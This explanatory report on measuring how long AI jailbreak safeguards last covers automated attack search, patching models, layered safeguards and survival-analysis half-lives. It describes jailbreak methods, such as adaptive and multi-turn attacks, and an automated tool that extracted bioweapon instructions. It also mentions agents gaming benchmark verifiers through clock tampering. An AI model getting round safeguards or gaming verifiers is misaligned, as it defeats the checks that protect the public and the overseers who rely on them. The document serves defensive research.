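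Automation is a more serious threat to the protection itself. Hours of expert work are a good measure of how hard a safeguard is to break only while experts have to do the work. During the New York Times reporters' visit, the Institute's team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed chatbot until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Building such a tool takes skill, but running it again takes much less. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the June version of Franco's study, found that most of the attacks that still get through come from adaptive search, which computers can run.

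Developers can detect automated attacks more easily than attacks by a patient expert, because automated attacks make so many requests. An account that sent 660,000 queries about biological weapons would be hard to miss, and the developer could close it long before the attack finished. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would cost more and create more chances to get caught.

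The cost of a jailbreak may therefore come to depend less on how well a classifier screens each message and more on how quickly the developer notices a pattern across many messages. Existing contests don't measure this well because their organizers want contestants to keep trying. A better test would run the same automated attack on each new version of the safeguards, with account closures in force, and record how far the attack got and how much it cost.

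## Can repeated patching ever be complete?

Anthropic has rebuilt its strongest classifiers several times, and people have found new weaknesses each time. Two mathematical arguments suggest that no fixed defense can block everything. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement, and *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues from it that the same limit applies to any fixed set of guardrails. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can catch every program with a given dangerous behavior, because infinitely many programs share that behavior.

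Developers do change their defenses, however, so Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* when repeated discovery and repair would be enough. In their model, patching can be complete only under conditions that real developers seldom meet.

### A model of discovery and repair

In each round of the model, the defender finds some attacks that work and blocks them with a patch before the next round begins.

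| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The set of attacks that people could use against the system |
| N | The number of attacks in X |
| D_t | The attacks that the defense blocks at the start of round t |
| V_t | The attacks in X that are still open at the start of round t |
| Z_t | The attacks that the defender discovers in round t |
| ε | The minimum chance that a round reveals any particular open attack |
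| R_1 to R_m | Regions, each a group of attacks that a single patch can block |
| η_i | The minimum chance that a round reveals an open attack in region R_i |
| T | The first round in which no attack is open |

The main result needs three assumptions: each round, every open attack has at least probability ε of being discovered, every discovery leads to a patch that works, and no later update undoes a patch. A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of the N attacks survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This limit shrinks toward zero as t grows, so if X is finite, the defender will eventually block every attack.

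A finite set can still be too large to work through. A model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10^100 different messages just 20 pieces long. Even if only a tiny fraction of them are attacks, nobody could patch them one by one.

### How many rounds completion takes

Suppose that all N attacks start open, that each round reveals one attack at random, and that the patch blocks only that attack. Majumdar and Chavan use this case as an example, although their theorems allow several discoveries per round. When k attacks are still open, a round reveals one of them with probability k/N, so the expected wait for the next useful discovery is N/k rounds. Adding the waits as k falls from N to 1 gives

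N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/2 + N/1 = N × H_N,

where H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For 1,000 attacks, H_N is about 7.485, so repairing them all takes about 7,485 rounds. The first 500 repairs take about 693 of those rounds, and the last ten take about 2,929. With ten attacks left, a developer finds nothing new in about 99 of every 100 rounds and could easily conclude that the work is finished.

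Broader patches greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. After finding one attack that uses a story, the bakery's developer might block every recipe request set in fiction, including plays and poems. If the 1,000 attacks fall into 20 equal regions that don't overlap, and each patch closes a whole region, the same reasoning gives 20 × H_20, or about 72 rounds.

When the regions overlap or differ in how easily testers find them, Majumdar and Chavan give a general upper bound:

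expected T ≤ 1/η_1 + 1/η_2 + … + 1/η_m.

If each round reveals a region with probability η_i, finding that region takes 1/η_i rounds on average. In the example, every η_i is 1/20, so each of the 20 regions takes an average of 20 rounds to find, and the bound adds these averages to get 20 × 20 = 400. This is much higher than 72 because the bound adds the waits as if the defender had to look for one region at a time, even though any round could reveal any of the regions.

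Real patches probably fall between these two cases. In published tests, the best patches stopped most close variants of an attack but far fewer attacks from other families.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose each round has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing one particular region of the 20. Patching all 20 then takes at least 10,000 rounds on average, however quickly the developer closes the other 19. An attacker who happens to specialize in that region could find it much sooner.

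The chance of discovery can also fall over time, for example if testers lose interest in a kind of attack. Majumdar and Chavan show that the developer is still certain to find the region eventually if the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/t, starting from round 2, the region stays open through round n with probability 1/n, which shrinks to zero, so the developer eventually finds it. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the region has a 50% chance of staying open forever.

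If a patch closes its region only with probability r_i, η_i × r_i replaces η_i in the bound. When half of all patches fail, the expected time in the example doubles to about 144 rounds and the bound doubles to 800. This assumes that each new discovery gives the developer another real chance to fix the problem. If no available repair works, r_i is zero and the region stays open. This may be true of some kinds of prompt injection, because language models do not firmly separate instructions from other text.

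Later patches can undo earlier ones. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a model that was patched for toxic language, biased answers and a third risk, one after another. The toxicity patch alone brought the toxic rate down to 43%, but the rate rose back to 85% after the later patches. Training the three patches separately and then merging them gave a toxic rate of 99%, no better than having no patch.

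Majumdar and Chavan leave this problem to future work, but a simple example shows how much it matters. Suppose that in each round every open region has a 5% chance of closing and every closed region has a 1% chance of reopening. In the long run, a sixth of the regions, or about three of the 20, will be open on average, no matter how many more rounds follow.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing list of known attacks and a list of harmless requests, and releasing an update only if it blocks all the attacks and allows all the harmless requests. This ensures that each update still blocks the listed attacks, but unlisted variants that an earlier patch blocked could start working again unnoticed.

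New model abilities make new attacks possible. Many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, became possible when models could read prompts long enough to hold many examples. Majumdar and Chavan represent this as a series of growing finite sets of attacks, one for each limit on conversation length. The defender eventually blocks each attack, but at every moment some other attack may be open.

If a new vulnerable region appears every ten rounds and each takes 20 rounds to find on average, about two will be open to attack at any time. Automatic repair can also fail when a new kind of attack appears suddenly. In one case, a filter that retrained itself every week missed most attacks of a kind it had never seen.

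### Making attacks unprofitable

A developer might not need to finish patching if looking for the remaining attacks takes more effort than it is worth. The paper models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defender first chooses how quickly to discover weaknesses (rate m) and how quickly to repair them after a break-in (rate μ). The attacker then decides how much effort to make.

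The attacker gives up when the product of the defender's two rates, m × μ, is at least v × r / c_A. Here v is what an exploit earns per unit of time while it works, r is how quickly each unit of effort finds one, and c_A is what a unit of effort costs. If v is 4 and both r and c_A are 1, the defender's product must be at least 4. A defender with both rates at 1 falls short, and the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates would deter the attacker.

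The values are illustrative and don't come from real attacks. The condition assumes that an exploit earns money steadily until someone patches it. That may be true for a criminal who sends phishing messages every day, but a person who needs one set of weapon instructions gets the full benefit within hours, so a quick patch afterward would do little to deter them.

### Repeated repair in experiments

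Experiments on language models show large gains from the first rounds of patching and smaller gains from later ones. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained an attacking model against Llama 3.1 8B, then trained Llama on the attacks that worked. They tested the resulting model with five other attack methods and scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. One cycle lowered the average score from 0.479 to 0.272, and three cycles lowered it by 76% in total, with each cycle adding less than the one before.

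The gains were uneven. The first cycle reduced the score of PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompts after each refusal, by only 20% to 28%. On one benchmark, translated attacks became slightly more effective, so the training seems to have weakened some existing protection. The repaired model also answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that were worded to look dangerous.

*EvoDefense* (2026) reports a similar pattern over ten rounds of repair. Most models made their largest gains between the first and second rounds. On a small Qwen model, for example, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 8.1% to 2.8%.

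Shrinking gains may mean that few weaknesses are left, or that the attacker used in the repairs can no longer find new attacks. *Peer Pressure* (2026) cites a model by Wen and colleagues that supports the second explanation. Training against an evolving attacker cut the success rate of single-message attacks from 36.5% to 2.3%, but that of multi-turn attacks fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. A developer who tested only single-message attacks would have thought the work was almost complete.

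### A defense that learns during the attack

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system (SED) that learns from successful attacks while it is in use. After an AI agent finishes a task, a language model checks the full record for harmful actions by the agent. If it finds any, SED writes a short policy that describes the warning signs and how to respond. SED groups related policies under a more general one and adds the most relevant policies to the agent's instructions for later tasks, so the agent needs no retraining.

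Le and colleagues used two automated attackers that revise their prompts based on the agent's replies. The table compares SED with the best of four other defenses in each test.

| Model | Attacker | No defense | Best other defense | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
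| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED had the lowest attack success rate every time, but its lead was large only on DeepSeek and in one of the two GLM tests.

Another experiment supports the theory's emphasis on broad patches. When SED only recalled past attacks on DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning those attacks into policies lowered it to 28.1%, and grouping the policies under more general ones lowered it to 17.8%.

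Le and colleagues also measured how much continued learning adds. In one long run of X-Teaming against GLM 5.2, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came early, as in the experiments on repeated training.

SED learns nothing from attacks that the agent refuses, so each new policy requires at least one successful attack. Letting an attack succeed may be acceptable for minor harms but not for weapons. SED was also tested only against attackers with a fixed number of queries, and Le and colleagues expect it to be less effective against attacks very different from those it has already seen.

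### Two contests over computer code

Repeated repair appears to work much better in some contests over computer code than in others. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repaired flawed software and another attacked the result. The attacker could read each patch before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code.

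The attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or no longer did its job, so the 98% figure is not the share of working repairs that the attacker got past. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, and the rounds were not independent because the same agents continued from one to the next. In at least one round, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then found a way around the patch.

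A separate count from the same study is more informative about incomplete repairs. The original exploit had stopped working in 524 periods of testing during the defender's work, but another exploit still succeeded in 92 of them (about 18%). Some of these periods involved unfinished patches.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The paper covers benchmarks for AI agents, in which a program called a verifier checks whether the agent completed its task. Agents can sometimes trick the verifier, for example by tampering with the clock on KernelBench, which tests how fast an agent's code runs.

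The method repeats a cycle with three roles. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer patches the verifier, and a solver checks that the patched verifier still accepts honest work.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Publicly known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | New attempts by a stronger model | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Publicly known exploits | 50% | 39% |
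| Terminal Bench | New attempts by a stronger model | 39% | 17% |

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how they tested the repairs. Heldt and colleagues' attacker read each patch and responded to it. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected one static set of test attacks and ran it against every version of the verifier. However, the hacker inside the loop, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations. The 0% therefore shows only that the verifier stopped every attack in the test set.

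The hacker-fixer loop also benefited from making many repairs before the final test and from letting fixers share patches between tasks. KernelBench tasks all use the same verifier code, so a single patch could help with every task. The final verifier for one task combined repairs that fixers had developed on 13 others. The loop did less well on Terminal Bench, where tasks vary more. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the verifier can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so no patch to the verifier could enforce the overwriting.

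After the KernelBench run, the patched verifier rejected every honest solution in the test. The patches had broken a common programming method. To save compute, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution that didn't use this method, so it didn't expose the problem. A fixer noticed and corrected the problem in iteration 11, but later updates from the shared collection overwrote the correction. After the run, the researchers had the fixer relax two defenses. The verifier then accepted more than 90% of honest solutions and still blocked every attack in the test set. On Terminal Bench, which used a real solver, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

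### Do layers extend a safeguard's life?

A developer who can't finish patching one safeguard can add another. An attacker then has to beat both at once, and either safeguard can keep blocking attacks while the developer repairs the other. The second safeguard helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first.

If each safeguard lets through 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 5% × 5% = 0.25% get past both. More generally, if the safeguards let through shares p_1 and p_2, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

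p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √[p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2)].

If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. This rises to about 2.6% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second safeguard adds no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on the older open model Vicuna 7B, using an automated attacker with information about which defenses were in use. The strongest safeguard, a separate safety classifier, let through 3% of attacks by itself. All seven together let through 2.3%, so the other six added little protection.

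Without that classifier, the remaining six layers together let through 57.3% of attacks. Multiplying their individual rates would have predicted about 14%. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction of 47.3% by counting the harmful requests on which all six had failed when attacked separately, but this was still too low. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, some of which change the prompt or the model's answer. The six layers did slightly better than the best single layer, which let through 64.7%. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger layer alone.

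The layers also blocked more harmless requests than expected. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate results.

These results come from weak safeguards on old 7-billion-parameter models, and several of the layers blocked almost none of the attacks on their own. The layers in companies' current systems may combine better. But the strongest layer, the safety classifier, was less reliable than it first appeared. It let through 19% of attacks written by a language model, although this attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

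Layers that work in different ways may be less likely to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes had been independent, 1.1% of dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to only about 1.3 independent layers (0.105^1.3 ≈ 0.052). When Yang combined a judge with a fixed list of rules, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

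But nobody was trying to beat these safeguards, and Yang warns that someone who knows the list could word a dangerous action to get past it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of cases from areas they weren't written to cover.

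## How can a safeguard's half-life be measured?

The usual method for estimating how long a safeguard will last is survival analysis, which doctors and engineers use to study the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Here, the event is an adversary breaking the safeguard. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but the result depends heavily on choices the researcher makes before the test starts.

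### Setting up the test

The researcher first has to keep the safeguard at one version throughout the test. If the bakery's developer retrains the chatbot's classifier halfway through, the result describes neither the old classifier nor the new one. Some products change quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier from the security company Sangfor that went from version 0 to 6. In two months, the classifier's automatic update system shipped protection against 14 of 15 new threats.

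A developer may care more about the whole service, with patching switched on. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to test this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. If the developer patches once a day, a paid attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could get every answer on the list before the next patch, but a real criminal might have use for only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues would therefore run the patching during the test every 24 hours or after three successful answers, whichever comes first.

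The next choice is what counts as a break. Suppose an attacker gets the lemon cake recipe after 3 hours, answers to half of a list of recipe questions after 20 hours, and a single method that works on the whole list after 70 hours. The safeguard lasted 3, 20 or 70 hours, depending on the definition. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of harmful requests each attacker has completed against the hours spent, so a reader can find the lifetime for any threshold.

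If a single success counts as a break, the number of attempts matters a lot. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores across ten answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. By their strictest definition of success, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers on the first try, but when they sent each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them.

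If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

When p is 1%, this passes 50% at the 69th attempt, so the safeguard's half-life is 69 attempts.

The researcher also needs a unit for measuring how long a safeguard lasts. Calendar days help a developer predict when the next repair will be needed, but expert hours and queries are better for comparing safeguards. Money can be used to compare human attackers with automated ones. Whatever the unit, the researcher should record how the attacker used the available time, queries or money. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrites its prompts succeeded on 64% of requests and a fiction-based attack on 32%. When each could collect at most five answers per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate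 searches to one, which may have hurt it as much as the smaller number of answers.

Finally, the researcher has to choose the test attackers, since a novice may need far longer than an expert to break the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues want attackers at least as skilled as the people the safeguard is meant to stop, with the same access to other AI models, published jailbreaks and black markets. The attackers should earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer.

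Account closures are awkward to include in the test because they keep interrupting it. Clymer and colleagues would let the attackers keep their accounts but add time to their totals whenever the developer would have closed one. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get a new account.

### Survival, hazard and half-life

The survival curve, S(t), is the share of safeguards that still work after t hours of attack. It starts at 100% and can only fall. The half-life is the time at which it reaches 50%.

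The hazard rate, h, measures how quickly the remaining safeguards are breaking. If 100 safeguards still work after 20 hours and two of them break in the next hour, the hazard rate is about 2% per hour, no matter how many broke earlier.

If the hazard never changes, survival falls exponentially:

S(t) = e^(−h × t), so half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h.

At a constant hazard of 2% per hour, a safeguard has a half-life of about 35 hours, and one that has already lasted 35 hours has an even chance of lasting another 35.

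A researcher may have only the probability P of a break within some period t. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, a paper on software flaws, convert it to a constant hazard with the formula

h = −ln(1 − P) / t.

For example, a 30% chance of a break within 30 days corresponds to a hazard of about 1.2% per day and a half-life of 58 days. The chance of a break within 90 days is then 66%, not three times 30%.

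### Ten safeguards under attack

Suppose attackers spend up to 100 hours on each of ten safeguards. Six break after 2, 5, 5, 12, 30 and 60 hours. The other four survive, so the researcher records them as censored at 100 hours, which means only that they last longer than that.

The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard way to draw the survival curve. Each time a safeguard breaks, the researcher multiplies the curve's current value by the share of remaining safeguards that did not break at that moment.

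| Hours of attack | Working just before | Breaks | Survival afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 100% × 9/10 = 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 90% × 7/9 = 70% |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 70% × 6/7 = 60% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 60% × 5/6 = 50% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 50% × 4/5 = 40% |

The curve reaches 50% at 30 hours and stays there until hour 60. By convention, the half-life is the earliest time at which the curve reaches 50%, so here it is 30 hours.

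The median of the six break times, 8.5 hours, understates the half-life because it leaves out the four survivors, which were the strongest safeguards.

The constant-hazard method estimates the hazard by dividing the number of breaks by the total hours of attack. The six safeguards that broke lasted a total of 114 hours, and the four that survived were attacked for a total of 400 hours, so the hazard is 6/514, or about 1.17% per hour. The half-life is 0.693/0.0117, or about 59 hours.

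The two sound methods therefore give half-lives that differ by a factor of two. The survival curve assumes nothing about how the hazard changes, but with ten safeguards its half-life depends on the timing of a single break. The constant-hazard estimate uses all the data but can be badly wrong if the hazard changes. Its 95% interval is also wide, from about 27 to 162 hours.

It is easy to underestimate a safeguard's half-life by leaving out the prompts that never broke it. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models up to ten times. Llama 3.2 withstood all ten tries for 90% of the prompts, but the results table gives its median time to jailbreak as two tries, which can only be the median for the six prompts that worked. Phi-3 Mini withstood five tries for 57% of the prompts and all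 ten for 48%, so its true median was between six and ten tries, but the table again gives two.

When fewer than half of the cases break, the data can't give a half-life without further assumptions. This happened in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which tested how many attack plans it took to get AI agents to complete harmful tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer than a third of the tasks within the limit of ten plans.

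Talokar and colleagues therefore also report a restricted mean, which summarizes how early the breaks came within the time limit. The equivalent for the ten safeguards is the average time they lasted within the 100 hours, which is 514/10 = 51.4 hours. This average is valid even if most safeguards survive, but it can be compared only with results that use the same limit.

If no attack breaks the safeguard, the researcher can give only a minimum half-life. For example, if there are no breaks in 1,000 total hours of attack, and the chance of a break per hour is constant, the half-life is at least 231 hours with 95% confidence. Only a minimum can be given for the two models that withstood every attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

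### When the hazard changes

A constant hazard fits the ten safeguards poorly. Four of them broke in the first 12 hours, when the hazard was about 4.2% per hour, equivalent to a half-life of 17 hours. Over the remaining 88 hours, the hazard was about 0.5% per hour, equivalent to a half-life of 145 hours. The single half-life estimate of 59 hours therefore describes neither period well.

The hazard often falls because attackers try the easiest methods first. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that 247 of the 477 successful tree-search attacks on Fable 5 worked at the first step, as did 364 of the 670 on Fable 5.1. New successes had dropped sharply by the third step, even though over 90% of the attempts had not yet succeeded and the attacker still had plenty of targets.

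A group's hazard can also fall when none of its safeguards are getting stronger. Suppose half of the safeguards have a 20% chance of breaking each hour and the other half have a 1% chance. The group's hazard starts at 10.5%. As the weak safeguards break, the strong ones make up a larger share of those left, and the hazard falls toward 1%.

Shaffer and Voicu allow for a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution, whose hazard is

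h(t) = (k / λ) × (t / λ)^(k − 1).

Here λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Shaffer and Voicu measured the time from publication to listing in a US government catalog for 1,362 software flaws known to have been exploited. The best fit was k = 0.605, which makes the hazard on day 90 about a sixth of its day 1 level. Fitting the same kind of curve to the ten safeguards gives a k of about 0.57 and a half-life of about 53 hours.

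The hazard can also rise. Attackers who learn from each refusal may succeed only after many failures, as they usually did in Jain and colleagues' contests. In public use, the hazard can jump when someone publishes a new technique or releases a better attacking model. A constant hazard is most plausible when many people make independent attempts at a steady rate and learn little from one another.

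Topol found a falling hazard for Phi-3 Mini and a roughly constant one for the other two models. But those two models broke on only six and four prompts, which is too few to establish the shape of their hazard curves.

### Half of what?

The filter that Piet and colleagues left unchanged for nine months shows how much the definition matters. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If misses grew exponentially, their growth rate was

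ln(5.5 / 0.2) / 9 ≈ 0.368 per month,

so they doubled every 0.693/0.368 ≈ 1.9 months.

But the share of jailbreaks it caught fell only from 99.8% to 94.5%. If that share fell exponentially, the rate was

ln(99.8 / 94.5) / 9 ≈ 0.0061 per month,

and the filter would take about 114 months, or 9.5 years, to lose half of its ability to catch jailbreaks.

Both calculations use the same two measurements, but their predictions conflict. If misses kept doubling every 1.9 months, the filter would miss half of all jailbreaks after 15 months, not 9.5 years. Neither forecast is reliable, because two measurements can't show which curve is right and the attackers in this dataset weren't trying to beat the filter.

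A more useful measure would be the time until the filter's miss rate exceeds what the developer can tolerate. If that limit were 1%, for example, the exponential curve would put the filter's useful life at about 4.4 months.

### From hours of effort to days

A lifetime measured in effort becomes a calendar lifetime once one knows how much effort attackers make each day:

days until a break = hours needed / hours of attack per day.

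A safeguard that takes 40 expert hours to break lasts 20 days if experts spend a total of 2 hours a day attacking it, but only half a day if they spend 80. Popular products tend to attract more attacks, so they will tend to need repairs more often than obscure ones with equally strong safeguards.

This assumes that the attackers don't duplicate one another's work. Eighty hours a day might mean 40 people working two hours each. If they all tried the same ideas in the same order, they would still need 20 days. Real attackers probably fall in between, because they share some discoveries and repeat many failures.

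Davies said the Institute's experts took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. At two hours of expert work a day, those times would be 0.25 and 2.5 days.

Whether such a lifetime is long enough depends on how quickly a break leads to harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because a would-be attacker still had a long project to complete. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. If the harm took only a few days to carry out, that response would be too late.

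### Lessons from software

Software researchers have used survival analysis for years. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) lists studies of how long flaws last, how soon attack code appears and how long patches take to reach users. Many of these studies measure the time until a repair, so a long lifetime is bad, but the calculations are the same as for safeguards.

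Researchers first have to decide when a lifetime starts and ends. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) separates the time a flaw spends in the source code from the time attackers could exploit it. The exploitable period starts when the developer releases the faulty version and ends when a user installs the patch. Researchers usually can't see when users install a patch, so they use its release date instead, which gives a minimum length for the exploitable period.

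Excluding unfinished cases can make the measured time much too short. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured how long repairs to the Linux kernel took to reach versions of the Android kernel. The median was 21.5 days for cases where the repair had arrived, but at least 71.4 days when they included cases still waiting for it.

Such exclusions can be hard to notice. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2025) reports a median of 34 days to fix a published flaw and a 20% chance that it remains unfixed after 150 days. But the analysis includes only flaws that developers fixed within a year, which were 62,800 of 97,700 cases. If many of the excluded flaws took longer than a year to fix, the true median is higher.

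A half-life can also obscure how long the slowest cases last. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) defines the half-life of a flaw in shared Java code as the time until fewer than half of the libraries that depend on the code are still affected. Many flaws had short half-lives, but only about 9% ever disappeared from every library's latest version. For safeguards, early failures may matter more than the slowest cases. Two groups of safeguards could both have a half-life of 30 hours even if a fifth of one group breaks in the first ten minutes.

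### Sources of error

As in Franco's study, the choice of judge can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages and sent them to three models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. 31 of one model's 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

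A judge's small errors add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of attempts as successes, even a safeguard that never fails will appear to have a half-life of 69 attempts. A judge that misses real successes makes a safeguard seem to last longer than it does. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of test cases. When people checked the two judges used by Talokar and colleagues, 98% to 99% of the judges' positive verdicts were correct, and the judges caught 93% to 94% of the real cases.

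A single run of an attack can give a misleading break time by chance, so researchers should repeat the whole attack several times. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the same unprotected model and found a correlation of only 0.62 between the two runs in which requests succeeded.

A safeguard may look unbroken because nobody has reported the break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Criminals have even less reason to report them. A developer's own records also leave out breaks that went undetected. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a security tool that stops 70% of attacks and misses the other 30% entirely. Judging by its logs, the tool would seem to stop nearly everything.

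A newer safeguard can look weaker than an older one just because better attackers tested it, which may partly explain Franco's results for Fable 5.1. Retesting an unchanged copy of the old safeguard with the new attackers would show whether this is the case, but outsiders usually can't run this test once a company withdraws the old version.

A developer can extend a safeguard's life by making it block more requests, but this can also raise its false positive rate. Researchers should run the same set of harmless requests at the start and end of the test, and compare lifetimes only between safeguards with similar false positive rates.

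If a company changes a safeguard without announcing it, an outside researcher may record the lifetimes of two versions as one. Sending a small fixed set of prompts every day would reveal some of these changes. When the version changes before a break, the researcher should treat the old version as censored on that date. But this works only if the reason for the change is unrelated to how close the safeguard was to breaking. If developers tend to replace safeguards that are about to fail, the survival curve will overstate how long safeguards last.

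### Has anyone published a half-life?

Nobody appears to have published a measured half-life for a set of AI safeguards. Topol and Talokar and colleagues come closest, using survival curves and recording survivors, but they measure how many tries or plans it takes to get each harmful request past a given model. Their results show how quickly one model fails across many requests, not how long different safeguards last.

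Failure-First, a research group that also sells AI safety services, gives the only explicit half-lives. It estimates that a typical jailbreak's success rate halves every 6 to 18 months as new models come out. This measures how well attacks work on successive models, not how long a safeguard lasts, and the group doesn't show how it calculated the range.

Failure-First also estimates half-lives for the methods that judge attacks, such as 3 to 6 months for keyword matching, but acknowledges that these are not measurements. One calculation assumes the keyword judge's initial accuracy, which nobody had checked. The general warning is reasonable, since a judge can become less accurate as models change how they phrase refusals, but the estimates are too weak to use.

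Measuring a real half-life would require many safeguards, the same kind of attacker for each, and a record of the ones that survived. Developers already collect much of this information when they pay people to attack their models, but they mostly publish it as success rates or stories about individual jailbreaks, which outsiders can't combine into a survival curve.

### What a study should report

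At a minimum, a study that gives a safeguard's lifetime should include:

- the exact versions of the model and its safeguards, the dates of the test, and any changes during it
- what counted as a break, including the subject, the number of requests and the detail required
- the clock, the maximum effort for each safeguard, and the rule for stopping
- the number of attackers, their skill, pay and tools, and what they knew about the safeguard
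- whether the developer patched the safeguard or closed accounts during the test
- the break time of every safeguard that broke, and the total effort spent on every one that survived
- the survival curve with its margin of error, and any assumption about the hazard behind a stated half-life
- the false positive rate at the start and end, on the same harmless requests
- how often the judge was wrong when people checked its verdicts
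- how the researchers looked for breaks that nobody had reported to them
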